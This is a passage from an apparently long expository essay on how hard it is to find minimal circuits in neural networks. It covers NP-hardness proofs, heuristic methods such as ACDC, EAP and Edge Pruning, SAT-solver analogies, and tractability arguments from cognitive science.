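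The difference is not large for any town. In a smallest plan, each guard covers at least one street that no other guard covers, so there are at least as many streets as guards. Doubling the number of guards therefore makes the circuit less than a third larger.

The earlier argument with long chains of neurons avoids this obstacle. Assuming only P ≠ NP, it rules out polynomial-time approximation within any constant factor for networks with several outputs.

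### Exact agreement and stepped outputs

Besides the conjectures, the theorems assume particular definitions of a network, a circuit and a match between them. Adolfi and colleagues require the circuit's output to equal the network's exactly. Compared with the scores that experimenters use, this is less strict than it sounds, because the output is usually a yes/no decision that a step function makes from a number. The circuit and the network can make the same decision even when their numbers are far apart.

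The clique proof relies on the step function. In the example with five vertices and five edges, the network's score was 3 and the triangle circuit's was 1. Without the step function, an exact match would require all five edge neurons, so there would be no smaller set to search for.

The vertex cover proof does not need a step function. The last neuron has activation 1 in the whole network and either 0 or 1 in any circuit. Finding a circuit whose final activation is within 0.9 of this network's is therefore the same problem as finding an exact match, and the complexity doesn't change until the tolerance is so large that every circuit passes. Adolfi and colleagues say that many of their proofs avoid step functions or have alternatives that do, and conclude that step functions are probably not an important source of hardness. They leave open how the complexity changes as the tolerance grows.

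The hardness proofs extend to real-valued inputs by using networks that ignore their input, with the input weights set to zero and constants supplied through the biases. The same construction answers the objection that a useful circuit may fail on some examples. If a network and its circuits ignore the input, a circuit that matches the network on one example matches it on all of them, so requiring agreement on only a tenth of a list of examples is just as hard as requiring it on the whole list.

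Still, allowing continuous values can change a problem's complexity. Adolfi and colleagues mention linear programming, which can be solved in polynomial time with real-valued variables but is NP-hard when they must be 0 or 1.

### Units other than neurons

Adolfi and colleagues treat each neuron as a unit, as interpretability researchers who study MLPs recommend, because neurons reflect the network's computations better than whole blocks do. They accept that larger units would simplify the search. GPT-2 small, for example, has 12 layers, each with one attention block and one MLP block. These 24 blocks have about 16.8 million subsets, few enough to test one by one, but a circuit made of whole blocks explains little.

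Many automated methods remove connections instead of neurons. This version of the problem is also NP-hard, which can be proved with the clique network, although the paper does not include the argument. Each active edge neuron needs two incoming connections and one outgoing connection, and each vertex neuron needs its connection from the input. The triangle circuit therefore has 3 × 3 + 3 = 12 connections. The path BC, CD, DE touches four vertices, so its circuit has 13, and as before, only a clique meets the limit.

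### From perceptrons to transformers

Adolfi and colleagues study multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) partly because transformers contain them. Their other reasons are that some competitive architectures consist entirely of MLPs, that interpretability researchers actively study MLPs, and that earlier theorems about input features use them, which makes the results comparable. For language models, the link to transformers matters most. They argue that their results bear "to some extent" on the search for neuron-level circuits in transformers.

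That wording is cautious because a transformer has other parts, and most language-model circuits consist of attention heads. The following construction, which is not in the paper, shows that choosing heads is also hard. It reduces from the hitting set problem and needs one transformer layer and a one-word input.

With only one word to attend to, each head just applies a fixed linear map to that word's vector and adds the result to the residual stream, the running vector that all parts of the transformer read from and write to. Let each person be a head and each committee be an entry in this vector that starts at 0. A head adds 1 to the entry of every committee on which that person serves. The MLP block, which always stays in place, checks that every entry is at least 1:

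missingⱼ = relu(1 − entryⱼ)
output = step(½ − missing₁ − missing₂ − …)

With all heads present, the output is 1. It stays at 1 after some are removed exactly when the remaining heads include a member of every committee. For the three committees used earlier (Ann and Bo; Bo, Cy and Di; Ann and Di), the heads for Ann and Bo are enough, and no single head is. The smallest set of heads that keeps the output at 1 has the same size as the smallest hitting set, so no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate that size within any constant factor unless P = NP. The construction also works if removed heads take their activation from another input, as long as they write 0 on that input.

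Real transformers normalize the residual stream, so removing one head slightly rescales the other heads' outputs. Many also use a smoother activation function than ReLU. Neither feature is likely to make the problem easy, because a very large constant in the stream keeps the scale factor almost fixed, and large weights make the smoother functions resemble ReLU. A complete proof would have to bound the remaining errors.

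### Weights chosen by hand

Theorists chose the weights in all these networks rather than obtaining them by training. In 2024 Adolfi and colleagues wrote that their modeling choices ensure lower bounds on the complexity of real-world queries. This is right when the real problem is more general than the one they studied. For example, an algorithm that finds minimum circuits in every transformer would have to handle the transformers that contain hard perceptrons. But trained networks are a narrower class, and a problem that is hard for networks in general can be easy for them.

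The hard networks do not need perfectly tuned weights. In the clique network, we can lower the output's bias by ½, so that the score is ½ with just enough active edge neurons and −½ with one too few. If every weight and bias, including the zeros, then changes by a random amount of at most 1/(10VE), for a graph with V ≥ 5 vertices and E edges, the errors at the output add up to less than ½, and exactly the same circuits are sufficient. The example network tolerates changes of up to 0.004. Hardness is therefore not limited to isolated, exact values, but the tolerance shrinks quickly as the network grows, and the argument does not cover weights that are mostly random.

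Adolfi and colleagues defend worst-case analysis by arguing that too little is known about interpretability problems to assume anything more specific. Worst-case analysis shows which queries can be solved without further assumptions. They suggest measuring the structure of learned weights so that theorists could make plausible assumptions about the weights and analyze the average case instead.

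## Why heuristic circuit discovery works despite the theorems

Researchers routinely use programs to search language models for circuits. These programs often finish within hours and return a tiny part of the model that reproduces most of the behavior being studied. They are heuristics, meaning that they tend to give good answers but have not been proven to always do so. Whether their success conflicts with the hardness theorems depends on what the programs compute.

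### How the heuristics search

The main heuristics choose connections, or edges, rather than neurons. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges between its attention heads, MLP layers, input and output. Most methods remove an edge by patching it with an activation from a corrupted sentence, such as one with a different name.

ACDC, which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, tests one edge at a time. It patches the edge, runs the model, and permanently removes the edge if the output changes by less than a chosen threshold, so the number of runs grows in proportion to the number of edges. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024), Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues consider this too slow for CodeLlama-13B, a code-writing model with 3.9 million edges.

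Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of removing each edge instead of measuring it. It multiplies the difference between the corrupted and normal activations by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with that activation. Scoring every edge takes a few passes through the model, and the highest-scoring edges form the circuit. A variant, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the normal and corrupted inputs.

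The toy network with neurons a and b shows a weakness of scoring edges separately. On the input (1, 1, 1), removing either neuron alone doesn't change the output, so both score zero and a method that ranks by score could drop both. A method that deletes neurons one after another drops a, then keeps b because removing it would now change the output.

Bhaskar and colleagues' own method, Edge Pruning, gives each edge a number z between 0 and 1. A component then receives the sum of

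z × (normal activation) + (1 − z) × (corrupted activation)

over all its incoming edges. Gradient descent adjusts all the z values together. It tries to keep the output close to the model's while a penalty pushes most of the values to zero. At the end, the method rounds every z to 0 or 1.

Two methods from 2026 are designed to reduce computation further. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduces CircuitLasso, which records activations on ordinary inputs and never intervenes. It predicts each component's activation from those of earlier components with a linear formula, and penalizes large coefficients so that most become zero. The remaining coefficients define the circuit. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train one program to prune circuits for twelve behaviors, then applies it to new ones. The program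 is rewarded for removing edges and penalized heavily if the circuit becomes too unfaithful.

### Circuit sizes and faithfulness scores

Khadka compared the learned program with ACDC and EAP-IG on ten behaviors of GPT-2 small. The faithfulness score was

f = 1 − KL/KL_cut

where KL measures how much the circuit's predictions for the next word differ from the model's, and KL_cut is the same quantity with every edge removed. A perfect match scores 1 and the empty circuit scores 0. The table gives the number of edges each method needed to reach 0.9, or its best score if it fell short.

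| Behavior | ACDC | Model runs for ACDC | EAP-IG | Learned program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing "he" or "she" | 67 | 4,155 | 100 | 390 |
| Choosing a later year | 84 | 4,383 | 100 | 464 |
| Completing acronyms | 103 | 3,401 | 100 | 445 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 163 | 6,590 | 700 | 440 |
| Choosing the right name (Mary or John) | 211 | 11,918 | 1,000 | 1,123 |
| Reasoning about opposite statements | 155 | 9,782 | 2,000 | 700 |
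| Describing Python functions | 502 | 19,940 | 2,000 | 725 (f = 0.89) |
| Naming capitals | 113 (f = 0.72) | 5,171 | 3,000 (f = 0.89) | 650 (f = 0.89) |

ACDC found the smallest sufficiently faithful circuit for eight of the ten behaviors. The learned program used about 2,500 runs per behavior, but training it took about 600,000, and adapting it to each new behavior took another 40,000. EAP-IG needs hardly any runs once it has the scores. Its circuits were about as small as ACDC's on the first three behaviors, but it needed 13 times as many edges for opposite statements. A circuit with a good score can therefore be much larger than the minimum size.

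ACDC may have failed on capitals because its threshold limits the change from each removal but not the total. With a threshold of 0.001, 30,000 removals could together change the KL divergence by up to 30. In the name task, guessing between the two names at random corresponds to a divergence of only 0.69.

Bhaskar and colleagues compared methods on 200 examples of the name task, with circuits that kept 3.4 percent of the edges. EAP took 21 seconds and reached a divergence of 3.47. ACDC took over five hours and reached 0.92, which is still worse than guessing. Edge Pruning took 46 minutes and reached 0.25. Edge Pruning also found a 1,041-edge circuit in CodeLlama-13B for evaluating expressions such as "not False and True". The circuit answered 79 percent correctly, compared with 82 percent for the whole model.

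In a few artificial models, the correct circuit is known. Edge Pruning perfectly recovered the circuits of two small transformers compiled from short programs. Yin and colleagues tested CircuitLasso on 17 tasks from InterpBench, a collection of transformers with known circuits. It made an average of 3.16 errors per circuit, counting missing and extra edges, and took 16 seconds. EAP-IG made 2.98 errors and took 49 seconds, and EAP made 3.61 errors and took 34 seconds.

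### A small circuit need not be the smallest

Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC gets interesting results because it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which need only one component whose removal is known to break the circuit. ACDC runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the hard queries in general.

This explains why a fast method can return a circuit with some useful properties, but not why the circuit is small. The whole network can be quasi-minimal, yet ACDC's circuits contained only 67 to 502 of the 32,000 edges. Repeated halving would be enough to find a quasi-minimal circuit, and would take about 15 tests.

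The clique network from the NP-hardness proof offers a better explanation. Suppose the graph has 1,000 vertices and 100,000 edges, and we want to find a clique of ten. The network has 101,002 neurons. A heuristic that deletes neurons one at a time for as long as the output stays at 1 leaves 45 edge neurons, at most 90 vertex neurons, and the input and output neurons. This circuit has at most 137 neurons, about 0.14 percent of the network, and matches the network's output exactly, so the heuristic has succeeded by the usual measures. If the graph contains a clique of ten, there is also a circuit of 57 neurons, but finding it means solving the clique problem.

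A heuristic can return small, faithful circuits even on some networks where finding the smallest one is hard. But in networks built from the hitting set problem with long chains of neurons, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a circuit within ten times the minimum size unless P = NP.

None of the methods in these comparisons proves that its circuit is the smallest possible. In much smaller networks, Hadad and colleagues found that some greedily chosen circuits matched a lower bound on size, so those circuits were as small as possible.

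### Approximate agreement on a narrow dataset

Many circuits that experimenters accept would fail the exact queries. The CodeLlama circuit's accuracy was less than three percentage points below the model's, but the two gave the same answer on only 90 percent of the questions. If every answer was True or False, the model was right and the circuit wrong on about 6.4 percent of all questions, and the opposite happened on about 3.6 percent. These differences partly cancel in the accuracy score.

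The choice of examples matters too. Khadka used twenty pairs of sentences per behavior, and ACDC scored 0.90 on the name task with 211 edges. Bhaskar and colleagues used 30 sentence templates for the same task, and ACDC did worse than guessing even with roughly five times as many edges. The two experiments also differed in other ways; for example, Bhaskar and colleagues tested on sentences not used in the search. But within their own experiments, Bhaskar and colleagues found that ACDC and EAP came much closer to Edge Pruning when the name task had a single template, and they suggest that the simpler methods are good approximations only on simple tasks.

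The worst case remains hard under looser standards. As with the networks that ignore their input, requiring agreement on only a tenth of the examples can be as hard as requiring it on all of them. In any particular network, however, loosening the standard keeps every acceptable circuit and may add more. ACDC's circuit for capitals would have counted as a success with a target of 0.7.

### When many circuits would do

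Redundancy could also help a search, because a network with many sufficient circuits offers many possible answers. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough that they could list every circuit. In one network, which computed XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each, they found 85 circuits that reproduced its behavior perfectly.

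Interpreting each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate gave an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 across all the circuits. Many were incompatible. For example, XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A and not B, or B and not A", which are different algorithms that give the same answers.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons wide to five, the median number of combinations of a circuit and an interpretation rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced this number, but the effect leveled off after four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits.

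Still, good circuits can be numerous and yet make up a tiny share of all circuits. Khadka replaced the circuits for seven behaviors with random ones of the same size, and every random circuit had a faithfulness score of about zero. So redundancy does not make the search so easy that any circuit works.

When two components are redundant, deleting components one at a time can remove one and then keep the other, whereas scoring each component separately can undervalue both, as in the toy network. The name task has known backup heads, which may be one reason EAP-IG needed almost five times as many edges as ACDC on that task.

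### The precedent of SAT solvers

SAT is NP-complete, yet SAT solvers handle many large industrial problems. For example, engineers used them to help validate parts of Intel's Core i7 processor. The same kinds of solver can need exponential time on random formulas. *An Atypical Survey of Typical-Case Heuristic Algorithms* (Hemaspaandra and Williams, 2012) discusses two kinds of structure that might make the industrial formulas easier.

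One possible explanation is repetition. A formula that describes a computer chip contains many copies of the same parts, so a short program could write it out. But a formula with a short description can still be hard to solve. The claim that 101 pigeons fit into 100 holes, one per hole, is easy to describe and obviously false, but standard solvers struggle to refute the formula for it unless they have special techniques for exploiting symmetry.

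The other is a small "backdoor", a set of variables that, once set, make the rest of the formula easy to solve. If a formula with 100,000 variables has a backdoor of 15, a solver given the backdoor needs to try at most 32,768 settings, each followed by a fast calculation. Experiments have found small backdoors in many industrial formulas, and solvers are good at choosing variables from them. Random formulas typically have much larger backdoors. Hemaspaandra and Williams point out that this doesn't explain why practical formulas have small backdoors.

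Training might give neural networks helpful structure too. The most convenient kind would be additivity, where the effect of removing several edges is the sum of their individual effects. If EAP also measured those effects accurately, the highest-scoring edges would form a minimum circuit, just as ranking features by weight gives the smallest sufficient reason for a linear classifier.

The experiments suggest that some behaviors come close to this. EAP-IG needed only 100 edges for pronouns, later years and acronyms, about as many as ACDC, but it needed far more for other behaviors. Khadka also found that 30 to 50 percent of the edges in the learned program's circuits scored too low to be included in a circuit of the same size chosen by score alone. Deleting these edges reduced faithfulness for nine of the ten behaviors, so choosing by score alone would have left out edges that mattered.

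CircuitLasso's results on InterpBench are weaker evidence for helpful structure in ordinary models. Researchers built InterpBench's transformers around known circuits, which may make those circuits easier to find than the ones in ordinary models. The same is true of the compiled programs whose circuits Edge Pruning recovered.

SAT solvers also have a much better record of verified success than circuit heuristics. Anyone can check a satisfying assignment, and many solvers can produce a proof that no such assignment exists. Researchers can check that the circuit a heuristic finds works, but the heuristic can't establish that no smaller circuit would work. The success of SAT solvers makes it plausible that trained networks are easy cases, but researchers have not yet tested this for minimum circuits in language models.

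### What it means to be nearly always right

Hemaspaandra and Williams also explain that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time heuristic for an NP-hard problem can be wrong on only polynomially many inputs of each length (at most n³ of the n-bit inputs, for example). The same limit applies to heuristics that answer "don't know" instead of making mistakes.

There are 2ⁿ inputs of n bits, so for n = 1,000, a billion errors would be about 10⁻²⁹² of all inputs. The theorem rules out algorithms with error rates this small for every n, but it doesn't rule out algorithms that are wrong once in a million cases, or even once in 10¹⁰⁰.

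Buhrman and Hitchcock proved a stronger theorem in 2008 that raises the minimum number of errors, but this minimum can still be a small share of all inputs. Unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, no fast heuristic for an NP-hard problem can keep its errors below 2^(n^ε) for every ε > 0. The theorem doesn't rule out a heuristic that makes only about 2^√n errors. For n = 10,000, that is 2¹⁰⁰ errors among 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ inputs.

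A trick called padding shows that some NP-hard problems do have heuristics this good. Padding adds m² ones to the end of each m-bit question in an NP-hard yes/no problem. The new problem is still NP-hard, because adding the ones takes only polynomial time. A question of 100 bits now has 10,100 bits, and at most 2¹⁰⁰ strings of that length have the right form. If every other string counts as a "no", an algorithm that always answers "no" makes at most 2¹⁰⁰ errors among 2¹⁰¹⁰⁰ strings. This algorithm is almost always right, but it is useless for solving the original problem because it gets every "yes" question wrong.

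Counting errors over all possible inputs is therefore a poor guide to practical performance. *Average-Case Complexity* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2006) instead defines a heuristic's error rate relative to a probability distribution over inputs. For circuit discovery, the relevant distribution covers the networks people train and the behaviors they study. A heuristic might fail on all of these networks or none of them, and the theorems do not determine which.

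Adolfi and colleagues, citing Hemaspaandra and Williams, say that people often underestimate the limits on heuristics. These limits rule out a fast algorithm that finds minimum circuits in all but polynomially many cases, but they don't imply that heuristics must fail on GPT-2 or that they fail often.

### Circuits that change with the prompt

Some experiments suggest that the heuristics are less successful than their scores imply. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that different templates for the name task gave systematically different circuits, which grouped by prompt type. By contrast, earlier work found that the circuit for subject–verb agreement in Gemma 2B was very similar in English and Spanish.

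Bhaskar and colleagues also compared the circuits they found in CodeLlama when it was prompted with instructions and with worked examples. The circuits had 1,041 and 1,464 edges and shared 653, whereas two random circuits of these sizes would usually share none. With only the shared edges, the model still answered 72.5 percent of the questions correctly when given instructions. When given worked examples, it answered only 68 percent correctly, compared with 89 percent for the whole model. The two circuits therefore seem to share a core but not to be interchangeable.

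Such differences need not come from a failed search. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, studied addition in Gemma-2-2B with 64 combinations of number lengths. Sun scored each edge by its individual effect and compared the resulting rankings, without selecting a circuit. At one similarity threshold, the 64 cases formed five groups, such as sums with a longer first number and sums with a longer second number. Swapping two numbers of different lengths sometimes changed the model's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. NP-hardness cannot explain the differences, because this method does not search for combinations of edges. The model may process these sums differently. At a looser threshold, all 64 cases formed a single group, which suggests that they also share important components.

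Heuristics face a harder problem when very different circuits explain the same behavior on the same examples. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls this strong non-uniqueness. It measures overlap by dividing the number of edges two circuits share by the number that appear in at least one of them. If the overlap is small and both circuits are faithful, better search alone cannot determine which one to report.

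One possible reply is that different circuits may implement the same algorithm. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a way to test whether two models use the same algorithm without first describing it. The test alters components outside each model's circuit to produce variants that should work in the same way, then compares internal representations. If the two models use the same algorithm, a model's representations should be closer to the other model's about as often as they are closer to its own variant's. The score is 1 when the two outcomes are equally common and 0 when the same one always occurs. On the name task, scores averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family of models and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, but only 0.13 between the two families. This matched earlier manual analyses, which had found different circuits in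 the two families. However, the reply does not cover the XOR networks, because many of the interpretations Méloux and colleagues found describe different algorithms.

### Do the failures show that the problem is hard?

In hypothesis tests by Shi and colleagues, none of the four circuits from trained transformers met all three criteria. This is the most direct evidence that published circuits fall short. Each kind of failure means something different. A circuit that performs better or worse than the model is only an approximation. If information about the task remains after the circuit is removed, the network may have backup components. Superfluous edges are expected if the search found only a quasi-minimal circuit.

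Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have structure that makes ideal circuits easy to find, but they think the evidence so far is against it. They cite circuits that are unfaithful or not minimal, and results that vary widely between tasks and settings.

The best reply is that these failures would occur even if the problem were easy. A method that never looks for a minimum circuit will often miss it, so superfluous edges in its output are little evidence that the problem is hard. Better methods have also fixed some earlier failures. On the name task, Edge Pruning reached a divergence of 0.25, compared with 0.92 for ACDC, in about a seventh of the time. ACDC, in turn, found a circuit of 155 edges where EAP-IG needed 2,000. In these cases the older or faster method failed even though a polynomial-time algorithm could find a much better circuit.

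This reply weakens the case against helpful structure but does not show that such structure exists. Current evidence best supports a more modest explanation, that heuristics succeed mainly because people accept small circuits that approximately match the model on a limited set of examples. Redundancy and structure probably help with some behaviors, but nobody knows how much.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

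The missing measurement is how far a heuristic's circuit is from the true minimum. Brute force can provide it in very small networks. The digit classifier that Hadad and colleagues used has 34 neurons, and therefore about 17 billion possible circuits. Running all of them on one image takes roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations, which a modern graphics processor can perform in minutes. The same calculation would also count the sufficient circuits of each size.

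One could then run the heuristics on this network and change one condition at a time:

| Possible reason for success | Change to the experiment | Expected result if the reason is right |
|---|---|---|
| The heuristics solve an easier query | Score circuits by their distance from the minimum instead of by faithfulness | The heuristics often miss the minimum by a wide margin |
| Many circuits are acceptable | Train the network on more tasks, which leaves fewer spare circuits | The heuristics miss by more as the number of circuits falls |
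| Training creates helpful structure | Shuffle the weights within each layer | The heuristics do much worse on the shuffled network |
| Users accept approximate agreement | Require exact agreement on more varied images | The heuristics miss by more or keep most of the network |

The query still makes sense after shuffling, because the circuit only has to reproduce the shuffled network's output. Shuffling may change the number of sufficient circuits, so a fair comparison would need shuffled and trained networks with similar numbers of such circuits.

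A network of 34 neurons is too small to show how the difficulty of the search grows with size. For larger networks, one could translate the search into SAT and record how long a solver takes to find a minimum circuit and prove that no smaller one exists. If the time grew slowly for trained networks and exponentially for shuffled ones, that would be strong evidence that trained networks have structure that makes the search easier. If it grew exponentially for both, that would suggest only that this solver could not exploit any such structure.

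A test that needs less computation is already possible on GPT-2 small. ACDC's circuit for pronouns has 67 edges, so there are 50,183 ways to remove one, two or three of them. Testing them all would take about twelve times as many runs as ACDC used to find the circuit. If any removal left the score above 0.9, the circuit would not be subset-minimal. If none did, a smaller circuit might still exist, but it would have to leave out at least four of these edges or use edges that ACDC discarded.

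## Tractability analysis from cognitive science

The practice of stating a research question as a query and then proving the query hard came to interpretability from cognitive science. Cognitive scientists first used it to judge theories of what minds do. They later used it to study how hard it is to find such theories, and this second use led to its adoption in interpretability.

### Theories that would take a mind too long

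The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for a system that processes information. The computational level describes the function the system computes, the algorithmic level describes the steps it follows, and the implementational level describes its physical parts. A cash register and a child with a pencil both compute sums, but with different steps and parts. Marr thought it was easier to understand an algorithm by studying the problem it solves than by inspecting the hardware that runs it. But many functions fit any limited set of observations, so theorists need further constraints to choose among them.

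*The Tractable Cognition Thesis* (van Rooij, 2008) discusses the thesis that human minds, being finite, can only have capacities that take a feasible amount of computation. A theory is probably wrong if it implies that people solve an NP-hard problem in a second or two on every input. One version of the thesis, "P-Cognition", requires a polynomial-time algorithm, and van Rooij argues that this may exclude true theories. She prefers "FPT-Cognition", which also allows functions that are fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) for some parameter that stays small in practice.

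In one theory of analogy, for example, people understand "an atom is like the solar system" by matching the relations among the objects on each side. Finding the best match is intractable in general, but van Rooij, Evans and colleagues proved in *Identifying Sources of Intractability in Cognitive Models* that it is tractable when the match contains few objects. The atom example has two, the nucleus and an electron, which can pair up with the sun and a planet in only two ways. Ten objects on each side allow 3,628,800 pairings. If the theory is right, people should find good analogies quickly when there are few objects and do worse as the number grows. *Why is a raven like a writing desk?* reports an experiment designed to test this prediction. Evidence from other tasks is mostly favorable. *Tractability and the computational mind* describes several cases that fit FPT-Cognition but not P-Cognition,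 and one case of social reasoning in which people's difficulty did not match the computational complexity.

Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2012), in *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations*, reject the way many theorists defend an intractable theory, which is to add that people use heuristics. Suppose a theory claims that people compute a function f using a heuristic that gives a different answer on some inputs. The theory then makes two incompatible predictions for those inputs. Van Rooij et al. recommend revising the theory, which here would mean working out which function the heuristic computes.

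Another defense is that people might behave as if they had solved an intractable problem without solving it, just as birds fly without calculating aerodynamics. In *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of ‘as if’-explanations* (2014), van Rooij, Wright and colleagues reply that NP-hardness is a property of the function, so it applies equally to unconscious processes. Evolution could not have stored all the answers in advance either, because people can understand an unlimited number of new sentences.

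### From the mind's task to the scientist's

Minds do cognitive science, so the same analysis applies to it. In *How hard is cognitive science?*, Rich, de Haan and colleagues (2021) treated the scientist's task as a problem that takes observed behavior as input and outputs the process that produced it. The task is intractable even with complete data and no measurement error, as Against Professional Philosophy's *intractability in cognitive science further problems for mechanism* (2025) explains.

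Two years earlier, in *An Algorithmic Barrier to Neural Circuit Understanding*, Ramaswamy (2019) asked how many experiments it takes to understand a circuit in a brain. He imagines an animal trained to do one task, such as recognizing an odor. The experimenter has the complete wiring diagram, can record from every neuron and silence any group of them, and can choose each experiment based on the results of the last. He calls a sufficient circuit a "degenerate circuit" and a necessary circuit a "vital set". Neuroscientists already look for both. Some found, for example, that a simple movement task does not require the motor cortex.

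Ramaswamy counts an understanding as comprehensive only if someone who has it can quickly solve six problems. Three are to find a sufficient circuit of a given size, a subset-minimal one of a given size, and a minimum one. The other three are to find every neuron that all sufficient circuits share, to find a minimal vital set of a given size, and to count such sets. He reduces a known NP-complete problem to each of the six and concludes that, unless P = NP, the number of experiments must in general grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

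The reductions support a weaker conclusion, that no procedure can always succeed with only polynomially many experiments and polynomial time to plan them. But some NP-hard problems have algorithms that are faster than exponential. For example, if a town's streets cross only at junctions, an algorithm can solve the vertex cover problem for n junctions in about 2^(c√n) steps, for some constant c. The limit applies to experiments and planning together. Someone who knew exactly how every neuron behaved could simulate all the experiments and perform none, though the simulation might take exponential time.

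His other argument is about how many experiments can be done in an animal's lifetime. Most of the animals he considers have more neurons than there are seconds in their lives. A person has about 86 billion neurons and lives about 2.5 billion seconds, so one experiment per second for a whole lifetime would allow only one for every 34 neurons. At the same rate, the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and lives about three weeks, would allow about 6,000 experiments per neuron, but far too few to test each of its roughly 8 × 10⁹⁰ subsets of neurons. The lifetime limit does not apply to artificial networks, which researchers can copy and run in parallel for as long as they like.

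Adolfi and van Rooij proved that finding a sufficient circuit is hard even with complete maps and full access, and that it is also hard to approximate. They were addressing a dispute between implementationists, who want to explain cognition by starting from the brain's parts, and functionalists, who want to start from what the brain computes. The proof counts against implementationists who see missing maps and limited access as the main obstacles, but it doesn't settle the dispute in favor of the functionalists, since Rich and colleagues found a similar barrier to inferring processes from behavior.

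Both circuit studies modeled biological networks as abstract graphs. Adolfi and colleagues (2025) write that such results cannot inform circuit discovery in artificial networks, so they needed new proofs for multilayer perceptrons.

### Is full access a shortcut?

In a 2024 paper, Adolfi and colleagues use those proofs to argue against three beliefs. The first is that artificial networks are easier to explain than brains because researchers can see and alter everything in them. The second is that a network that performs well must contain a theory of its subject, which researchers can extract. For example, the psychologist Steven Piantadosi thinks that large language models contain a theory of language. The third is that methods that work on small networks will also work on large ones.

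Adolfi and colleagues dispute these beliefs, arguing that even separating the relevant circuit from the rest of the network, a very basic step, is intractable in general. Their proofs concern the query itself, so they cover every procedure that a person or a machine could follow. A theory should also let people answer questions efficiently, and a file of weights doesn't do this just because the answers follow from it. Adolfi and colleagues conclude that if the results hold more generally, insights inside a network could be as hard to find as insights about the world outside it.

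The argument shows that being able to observe everything in a network doesn't mean we can efficiently find what we want. It is much weaker as a comparison between networks and brains. Two NP-hard tasks can differ enormously in practical difficulty, and complexity classes do not measure the advantage of being able to run a model a million times in an afternoon. The theorems also concern small sufficient circuits, and a linguist might learn something about grammar from a language model without finding one. Of the three beliefs, the one about scaling is the most open to challenge, because success on small networks is weak evidence about problems whose difficulty may grow exponentially.

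### A framework with four levels

Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, propose a way to organize the search for explanations. They think many interpretability studies locate a component that affects a behavior without explaining what the component does. A similar problem arose in neuroscience, where supporters of projects to map all the connections in the brain expected the maps to reveal how the brain produces cognition. But a mental ability rarely corresponds to exactly one circuit, and choosing what to measure already requires assumptions.

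The framework is based on a four-level version of Marr's scheme, which he published with Tomaso Poggio in 1976. Vilas and colleagues illustrate it with factual recall in language models:

| Level | Question | Proposal for factual recall |
|---|---|---|
| Computational problem | What does the system do, and why? | Given a subject and a relation (France, capital), return the attribute (Paris) |
| Algorithm | By what steps? | Raise the scores of attributes linked to the subject, the relation or both; combine the scores; pick the highest |
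| Primitives | With which basic operations? | Key–value memories, in which a key detects a pattern and its value supplies associated information |
| Implementation | In which parts of the network? | MLP layers or attention layers |

A finding at one of Marr's levels narrows the options at the others. If key–value memories are the right primitives, for example, researchers would look for parts of the network that can act as keys and values. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, point out that without such interpretation the levels apply to a trained network only trivially, with the activation vectors as the representations and the whole calculation from input to output as the algorithm.

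At the top level, Vilas and colleagues recommend checking whether a proposed capacity is a problem that the architecture could solve with realistic resources. This check applies the tractable cognition thesis to AI, as Besold and Robere (2013) had already done in *A Note on Tractability and Artificial Intelligence*. It excludes nothing in the factual recall example, because the definition fixes the list of facts in advance and a lookup table would be enough. It matters more for capacities such as planning, which is NP-hard in many formulations.

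### One query through the working cycle

To apply the same approach to a hard query, researchers state it exactly, find what makes it hard, restrict or relax it, and then test whether the restriction holds in real networks. Adolfi and colleagues stress that this requires theorists and experimenters to work together, because regularities in trained networks suggest which parameters to study, and only experiments can establish whether those parameters stay small.

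The robustness query shows how this could work for GPT-2 small, which completes the sentence about Mary and John with "Mary".

1. **State the query.** Given a set H of attention heads and a number k, does the model still prefer "Mary" whichever k or fewer heads in H we remove?
2. **Find the source of hardness.** The source is the number of combinations of heads in H, not the depth of the network.
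3. **Restrict the query.** If H has 20 heads, about a million runs settle the question for every k. We could also keep all 144 heads and set k = 3, which takes 497,784 runs. But this second restriction soon becomes expensive, and k = 6 would take more than 11 billion.
4. **Test the restriction.** The answer for 20 heads is exact, but it tells us how much damage the whole model can absorb only if the heads that compensate for one another are all in H.

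After the last step, the researcher may have to start again. If H contained only the heads that normally copy the name, the query would probably return "robust" for most sentences because of the backup heads that Wang and colleagues found, but it would not identify them. To find them, a researcher could remove members of H, look for heads outside H that then favor the correct name more strongly, add those to H and repeat.

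If H stops growing at about 20 heads, the restriction is useful. At 60 heads there are about 10¹⁸ combinations, and the researcher needs a different parameter, perhaps the number of heads that respond when any one head is removed. Even if H stops growing, that is only evidence that the restriction holds, because a head outside H might respond only when two particular heads are both removed.

### Objections

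The most obvious difference between explaining minds and interpreting networks is that a theory of a mental capacity has to explain something people actually do. People understand analogies within seconds, so a theory that implies they can't must be wrong. Nobody has shown that researchers can reliably find minimum circuits. Researchers can also spend months on one network and accept that they will sometimes fail, so a hardness proof doesn't refute their methods.

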